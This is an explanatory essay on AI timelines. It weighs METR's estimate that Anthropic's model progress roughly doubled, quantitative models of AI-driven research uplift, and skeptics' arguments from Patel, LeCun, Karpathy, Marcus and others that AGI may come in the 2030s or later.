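Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

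Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
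|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in a year. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well. So the published scores alone are compatible with hardly any acceleration.

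METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

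Outsiders can't check how METR reached its central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic withheld it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say where a redaction mattered, and it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

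Two other details affect how far to trust that judgement. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities work and safety work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's own assessment was similar. Its public risk report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

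### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

To double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth per year, measured on a logarithmic scale. If training compute still contributes one, doubling the annual growth in effective compute from two units to four requires three from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must triple. If algorithms used to contribute two units and training compute one, doubling the total from three to six requires five from algorithms, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra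 gets the same range, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step needs a production function, which is an equation that relates what goes into research to what comes out. A common form is:

speed of algorithmic progress = c · L^α · K^(1−α) · A^(−β)

L is research labour, K is the computing power used for experiments, A is the current efficiency of algorithms, and c is a constant. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute. The terms with L and K form a Cobb-Douglas function, which Cotra uses. The last term makes progress harder as A grows, and β sets how quickly. Cotra describes this effect in words.

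If labour and experiment compute count equally, α is ½ and the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour.

The result depends heavily on how much experiment compute matters. The table shows the labour needed for three speed-ups in algorithmic progress when experiment compute stays on its old trend.

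| Role of experiment compute | 2 times | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts half as much as labour (α = 2/3) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Counts equally (α = 1/2) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Counts twice as much (α = 1/3) | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Counts equally at first, but limits progress to 4 times the old speed | 5.8 | 14 | 42 |

The last row uses a different function, (½L^(−½) + ½K^(−½))^(−2), in which labour cannot fully replace compute, so even infinitely many researchers could at most quadruple the speed of progress.

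The table implies that AI is helping researchers enormously if METR's estimate is right and compute matters a lot, but a reader who finds such large uplifts absurd can conclude instead that something other than AI caused much of the acceleration.

Cotra's final step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need even more labour to maintain the new speed. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, but have improved 2.5 times as fast as that for the past six months. They are now nine months ahead of schedule, which makes them 2.3 times as efficient as they would have been. With β at 0.3, the labour needed rises by another factor of 1.6, from 6.3 to about ten.

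Cotra also estimates about ten, but stresses that the true number could be substantially higher or lower. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about 12 times as fast in October. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close.

With a tenfold uplift, it is as if each researcher could read, think and hold meetings ten times as fast. This helps more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same uplift by hiring any number of people.

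### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers this a major gap. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, so experiment compute has probably grown faster than its previous trend.

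In Cotra's equation with equal weights, doubling experiment compute halves the labour uplift needed, from 4–9 to 2–4.5. Tadepalli cites a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the same doubling speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to have been about as important as AI.

If so, AI is still indirectly responsible for part of the increase, because it made the extra computing worth buying. But a company can't keep doubling the share of its chips that it uses for experiments, so an acceleration from that shift would be less likely to continue than one from better AI.

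Davidson thinks METR's findings count only against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The findings don't test a milder version that Davidson finds more plausible, in which computing power limits progress to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also show their benefits only in very large training runs, so researchers with ten times as many ideas could still have to wait for enough chips to test them.

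### How much faster staff really work

Staff reports are weak evidence for a large uplift. METR treats the Slack polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Tadepalli adds that people remember their most impressive bursts of work. Tadepalli used AI to write a review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks the review would have taken a full working week without AI, but would not claim to do everything five times as fast.

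One way around this problem is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than lose the best models. The 98% figure follows if a team's speed rises with the square root of its size. Matching a sevenfold speedup without AI would then take 7² = 49 times as many people, so with AI, about 2% of the researchers (1/49) could match the speed of the full team without it.

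OpenAI has asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing, to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3 times, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. This leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is higher, though not by much.

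Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though it says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026) estimated how much the increase would speed up research as a whole, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Every model implied that coding agents made researchers more than twice as fast. Other METR staff disagree with the assumptions, and AI may well write longer code than people do.

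The spread from 1.3 to 12 makes Cotra's agreement with the Slack polls much less impressive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how demanding even the lower claims are. A literal fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff working four times as fast. The author thought this very unlikely when Anthropic's staff first reported a fourfold gain.

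### Whether the speed-up will compound

Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it does depends on all three of Davidson's stages, which the production function can represent. Suppose research labour grows in proportion to A^λ, so that λ measures how much extra labour each improvement in AI provides. With experiment compute held fixed, the speed of progress is then proportional to:

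A^(αλ − β)

Progress accelerates if αλ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. With α at ½ and β at 0.3, λ must exceed 0.6 for progress to accelerate, so making algorithms ten times as efficient must provide at least four times as much research labour. If experiment compute counts twice as much as labour, it must provide at least eight times as much labour.

Davidson thinks METR's findings considerably strengthen the first stage, because AI now seems to provide much more labour for each point on the ECI than expected. The evidence for the second stage is only slightly stronger. The third also looks a bit stronger, since some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably came from research becoming easier. That matters less if AI caused most of the acceleration. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is far from inevitable.

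*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) This finding is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. It also covers only a year, and a bottleneck that appeared in 2028 could still delay AGI past 2030.

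### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply within a week of METR's report. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder (AI that a company would keep over its human programmers): November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

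One of their models in August was very simple. It assumes that the extra speed AI gives programmers, which is the uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate:

months left = d · log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift (U_now) was 2, that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift (U_AC) of 20, and that the doubling time (d) was 5 months. These estimates give 5 · log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the forecast was May 2028.

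The formula can also show how much the dispute over staff reports matters. The next table starts in November 2026 and keeps the target of 20. It applies uplift estimates for research as a whole to coding, where the true figure is probably higher.

| Current uplift | Doubling time of 5 months | Doubling time of 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Spring 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 2 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
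| 10 | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2027 |

Even the low estimate leads to an Automated Coder before 2030 if the doubling time is five months. Lifland and colleagues based that figure partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff exaggerate their extra speed, this doesn't affect the doubling time as long as they always exaggerate by the same factor, but it does if they have exaggerated more as the models improved.

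In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They combined METR's estimate of how much progress had sped up with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. For instance, the main AECI estimate is 1.9 times the historical rate, and counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

This was a great surprise to the group's own model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, meaning AI for which a company would give up the best human research team. It used several methods:

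| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain the acceleration | 2027 |
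| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first row gives two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs and the other does not. The fourth row gives two because one accepts the staff's reports and the other assumes that AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. The full model gives a date later than February if its runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the runs then grow more slowly.

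The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal data, often both. A mistake in those sources would shift most of the dates together. The group wanted to publish quickly and admits there may be errors in the modelling, though it doubts they would change the main conclusions. It had not settled why its earlier model was wrong, which makes the new runs of that model harder to trust.

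All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but is somewhat more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a serious possibility but warns against treating it as the baseline.

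### One company's acceleration

Anthropic's sudden improvement may have a more ordinary explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, each company sped up once, for a reason that doesn't involve AI research assistants.

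METR accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to explain why progress was still fast in October 2026, and METR's best evidence on that is secret. Sustained fast progress doesn't prove that AI was the cause, since OpenAI also kept up its higher speed after 2024, when coding agents were too weak to help much. A delayed gain from reasoning models would leave progress at its new, steady rate, whereas a feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research should make progress speed up again.

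There are hints of a second acceleration at OpenAI, where pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. But this is a different measure, and the record does not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

The recent progress could also be a single large jump. Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's previous models, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) suggests that it may just have been a bigger model, in which case progress could later return to a slower pace. It also notes that Anthropic may optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate Anthropic's own index.

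Anthropic's newer, unreleased models continued to improve quickly, which is evidence against a jump alone. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. The commenter still thinks the speed-up is now about twofold, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

Tadepalli observes that Google DeepMind closed most of the public gap in 2026, and that its own results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI research assistants now determined which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen behind. DeepMind's progress therefore suggests that other sources of progress still matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence about 2027, when the assistants will be better and more researchers will know how to use them.

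### From automated research to AGI

A Superhuman AI Researcher is not yet AGI under a broad definition, and METR's assessment provides no direct evidence about how far from AGI it would be. Tadepalli points out that many people who expect AGI to arrive late already accept that AI could automate AI research. They think the bottleneck comes afterwards, for instance in collecting data from fields where a computer cannot check the answers.

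Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to some AI research tasks, such as designing new evaluations and choosing a research direction. In November, METR tested public models by asking them to design new evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that is hard to train with reinforcement learning.

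The models are improving at them, though. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" for designing evaluations, and a year later it rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Two verbal grades are too little to extrapolate from reliably, but they don't suggest that judgement is out of reach.

Success at AI research could carry over to other work in two ways. Automated researchers could invent methods that learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field where examples are scarce. They could also build simulated workplaces and graders for tasks that have no single right answer. The AI Futures Project treats the step to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more research of this kind, which is why its forecasts for the two milestones are close together.

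But an AI can get some feedback only by waiting for results in the real world. An automated laboratory can test a new training method overnight, while a headteacher may need a year to learn whether a new timetable worked. Better learning methods would reduce the number of such results an AI needs, but not the time each one takes.

AGI could arrive before 2030 even if the step takes longer than the AI Futures Project expects. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived at the end of 2027, developers would have two more years to extend its abilities to law, medicine, management and other work. At five times the old pace, they would do ten years' worth of AI research in that time, but they would still have only two years of results from patients, pupils and customers.

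## The case for the 2030s or later

People who expect AGI in the 2030s or later mostly accept that AI is improving quickly. Some think it still lacks abilities that most jobs require, and that these will take years or decades to develop. Others think a very capable system may come early but its effects will spread slowly. The first group is predicting when the system will exist, and the second when its effects will be widespread, so forecasts of 2032 and 2045 may not conflict.

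In a survey of 475 AI researchers reported by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Voss (2026) links these doubts to diminishing returns from hardware and training data in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, whose headline refers to an older forecast.

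The result is hard to apply to late 2026, because the meaning of "current approaches" keeps changing. In early 2025 the phrase could still mean training larger models on more text. Reasoning models were only about six months old, and much of the progress Todd reviewed came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agent software. Respondents might disagree about whether these were the new ideas AI needed or more scaling. The same dispute would arise if a language model acquired a good long-term memory. The survey question was also about a method rather than a date, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a different method to produce AGI by 2030.

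### Learning on the job

The best-known argument that AGI will arrive in the 2030s or later because models lack a key ability comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In June 2025, he described spending more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce his podcast (Patel, 2025). He found it hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models, largely because they didn't improve with practice.

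A new employee who edits interviews learns from feedback and from seeing which clips attract listeners, and is far more useful after six months. A language model doesn't retain such lessons between sessions. The user can write better instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He concludes that large companies have not transformed their work with AI because the models lack basic abilities, rather than because managers are too cautious.

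The argument is about AI that can do white-collar work the way an employee does, so it applies directly to broad definitions such as LEAP's, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. It matters less for an Automated Coder, since programmers already write down much of what a newcomer to a project needs to know.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* gives 2032 as the date for humanlike learning on the job. By December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning within a year, but thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years.

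*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also points out that developers were paying other companies to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. It argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn such skills by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But a developer that expected its model to learn Excel unaided in two years might still sensibly pay to teach it now, because customers would pay for the skill in the meantime.

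Models have since become much better at mathematics and programming without learning on the job, which is consistent with Patel's argument. Holding a job is a harder test, and in late 2026 the two leading models still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

Those who expect earlier dates reply that a model doesn't need to learn as people do if it can read everything that has happened so far. Patel answers that this takes too much computation, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 2 million tokens to a billion makes the text 500 times longer and requires 250,000 times as many comparisons.

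Most jobs require fewer than a billion tokens, though. At 200 words a minute, an employee gets through about 30 million tokens in a year of work, so a billion is about 33 years' worth. Handling one year's worth would take a context 15 times as long as the 2 million tokens Patel started from, and about 230 times as many comparisons between tokens. That is expensive, but cheaper methods and chips could plausibly make up much of the difference by the early 2030s. Context length has not grown rapidly so far. GPT-6.2 accepts 922,000 tokens, less than half of Patel's starting figure.

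Notes take less computation than very long inputs, but they work better for facts, such as which supplier always delivers late, than for skills that people can't fully put into words, such as sensing that a client is about to leave.

Developers can also train a new model on what earlier copies did at work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about two months after GPT-6, so a lesson included in the training data could reach every user within months. But a company may not want its private experience in a model that its competitors use, and a separate model for each customer would cost more.

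Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that businesses would reorganise their work around what models can do instead of giving up when a model did not fit a job designed for a person. That is a good reason to expect large economic effects without continual learning, but not to expect a system that meets the LEAP definition, which is about the jobs as they are.

### Models of the physical world

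Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award, thinks language models lack something more basic, and the autumn's results in mathematics did not change his mind. On 12 October 2026, six days after OpenAI released hundreds of new results, he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from "world models", not from ever-larger language models. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he contrasted AI's ability to prove theorems and pass professional exams with robots' struggles with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training.

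His explanation is that language models work by predicting what comes next, which is much easier for code and mathematics because they follow strict rules. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) summarises his view that most of what happens in the physical world is less predictable. A system that tried to predict every pixel of a video would use most of its resources on details nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

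A world model predicts how a situation will change in response to an action, so that a system can compare several plans before it acts. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds them with a method called a joint-embedding predictive architecture. In simplified form, training tries to make this quantity small:

distance between Predict(Encode(x), a) and Encode(y)

Here x is the current observation, a is an action, and y is the observation after it. The encoder turns an observation into a short summary, and the predictor works with summaries instead of pixels. If a robot pushes a glass off a table, the model should predict that the glass will fall and probably break, but it can ignore where each splinter lands. Training also has to stop the encoder from giving every observation the same summary, which would make every prediction trivially correct.

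LeCun rejects AGI as a goal, so he gives no date for it. His standard is a system that quickly learns useful tasks, including physical ones. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so his argument applies to them only to the extent that desk work also requires an understanding of the physical world. Some desk work does, such as an engineer judging whether a mechanic could reach a bolt, but tax advice rarely does.

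LeCun's two tests are a robot that can do a task without training for it and a Level 5 self-driving car, which can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a person could manage. He said in October that neither existed, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. That comparison leaves out the roughly 16 years the teenager has spent watching how objects and people move. The best language models can also now do most of the basic tasks in Artificial Analysis' early robotics test. This is some evidence against the need for a new architecture, but those tasks are much easier than working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

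According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun said that today's AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He expects progress to come gradually, field by field. But AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. If AI is already original in those two fields, it could help develop world models sooner than LeCun expects.

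### Karpathy's decade

Skeptics often quote the ten-year estimate of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. In October 2025, Patel published an interview with him titled *AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy's estimate was for agents, by which he meant systems that you would hire like an employee or an intern (Willison, 2025). He thought agents were promising but far from reliable, and said, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work" (Fortune, 2025).

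His reasoning came partly from self-driving cars. *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, an online discussion of the interview, quotes his description of progress as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the first. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in roughly five years. At that pace, agents with one nine in 2025 would need seven to ten years to reach five nines, or 99.999%.

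METR's time-horizon curve has nearly the same property. For a task of fixed length t, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's 50% horizon. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, multiplies the odds by about ten. If β is 1, adding a nine therefore requires the horizon to grow about tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings. The table applies this to tasks that agents completed 90% of the time in October 2025.

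| Success rate on the same tasks | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | End of 2026 | Autumn 2027 |
| 99.9% | Early 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 99.99% | Early 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| 99.999% | Spring 2030 | Summer 2033 |

On the slower trend, each extra nine of reliability takes nearly two years, close to Karpathy's experience at Tesla. On the faster one, it takes just over a year. With β at 0.8, each nine takes about a quarter longer. The curve may also be too optimistic at high reliability, because models tend to fail some tasks every time, and METR did not design its tests to measure failures that occur once in 10,000 attempts.

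How long AI takes to become reliable enough for a job depends on how many nines of reliability the job needs. A self-driving car needs more nines because it makes many decisions a minute and a mistake can kill someone. An error in an accountant's draft is acceptable if a colleague will catch it, so two or three nines (99% or 99.9%) may be enough for much office work.

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of code he wrote himself fell from 80% to 20% in December 2025, and that by March he had hardly typed a line since December. He concluded that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", according to The Decoder, and admitted that his ability to write code by hand was slowly fading.

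This is a striking reversal from someone who had just predicted a decade, but it doesn't refute the march of nines. An agent can take over most of the typing with only one or two nines of reliability because a programmer can run the tests, read the result and ask for another attempt, but it would need more nines to work as an employee whom nobody checks.

### Unreliability outside familiar cases

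Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, does not think AGI is impossible. At an event in December 2025, he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for it (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). He objects that the models approximate patterns in their training data, so they do well on familiar cases but can fail on cases that differ only slightly.

Quattrociocchi, Marcus and colleagues cite studies published in 2025 in which models kept answering medical questions accurately even when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A model that can diagnose a scan without seeing it is probably relying on clues in the wording. They define AGI by what they consider the original standard, which is robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. Their argument is about capability, but the standard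 has no stated pass mark, so it is hard to say when a system has met it.

Marcus has made more precise predictions elsewhere. The Next Web (2022) published his list of things AI would not be able to do in 2029, and many of them reappeared in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks in December 2024:

- Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
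- Do the same for a new novel
- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
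- Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI could do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. He pays $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%.

The bet is harder for AI than it looks. A system that did everything except win a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel would score seven, and Brundage would lose. That system could still match a capable professional at most mental work, so a Marcus win in 2027 would not show that AGI, by a more ordinary definition, was still far away.

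In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" tasks. That April, however, he had called Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", according to a profile on YesPress.

OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers in October. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI or might have no generality at all. He thought outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure or the failure rate.

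In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

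His strongest point is about checking. A computer can immediately reject a false step in a proof, but it can't do the same for a merger or a treatment plan. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and drafts contracts. One of the ten tasks, translating proofs, also looks much closer now. The bet's organisers proposed testing this on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and a model that can help write 17 million lines of checked proof has at least most of the skill involved.

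Eliezer Yudkowsky draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same fact. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which he expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. He adds that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in about 2035.

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that progress depends on whether a task has a clear test. They disagree about how much important work has one, and whether better AI research would soon extend the methods to the rest. No result in mathematics can settle these questions. A similar jump in a field where people disagree about what a good answer is would be better evidence.

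### The breadth of real jobs

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who had worked at Epoch AI, gave a longer timeline on Patel's podcast in April 2025. Erdil expected that in about 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can. Besiroglu was somewhat more optimistic. They meant "everything" literally, so their definition is stricter than LEAP's 90% of tasks in each occupation and far stricter than the definition of an Automated Coder.

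Goldfeder and colleagues begin their argument with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many of our easiest tasks are hard for computers and some of our hardest are easy for them. They use walking and chess as examples. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, so the brain does these very efficiently and engineers struggle to match it. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and the brain does it clumsily, so machines can surpass people at it with much less computation.

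Erdil and Besiroglu infer that an AI's excellent reasoning is weak evidence that it can do the rest of a job. A remote project manager also needs to keep a plan coherent for months, read a colleague's mood on a video call, and notice that something is wrong without knowing what to look for. They expect each such ability to require far more computation and data than developers have used so far. The data may be harder to get than the computation, because the internet contains plenty of finished reports but few complete records of how people produced them. In April 2025 the two launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI can practise.

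Suppose AI still lacks four major abilities, and each requires a thousand times more training computation than the last. If training computation grows fourfold a year, each ability takes five years and all four take 20, which puts AGI in the 2040s. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, all four take 30 years.

Both inputs are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. If one very large model acquired all four abilities together, the wait would be five years instead of 20. Better algorithms could shorten it further, and automated researchers might find those algorithms sooner. The 20-year estimate therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the abilities arrive one after another, each at a huge new cost.

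The paradox correctly implied that AI would excel at abstract reasoning long before it could do ordinary jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu would therefore expect AI to prove famous conjectures, so such proofs alone are weak evidence against a late date. Faster progress on long, untidy projects would be much stronger evidence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

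### Invention, products and adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society. They do not forecast when a capable system will exist.

They separate three processes that people often treat as one:

- **Invention:** researchers develop new methods and more capable models.
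- **Products:** companies turn a model into something dependable enough for a particular use.
- **Adoption:** people and organisations start to use the products and change how they work.

Invention can be fast because a researcher can try an idea overnight. Product development is slower, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate to its developer but missed two thirds of the cases when hospitals used it. Adoption is slower still. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rebuilt them with a motor for each machine in place of a single steam engine. On this view, even if an AI could do a hospital administrator's job tomorrow, hospitals would need new procedures, contracts and rules about who is liable for its errors before they could use it.

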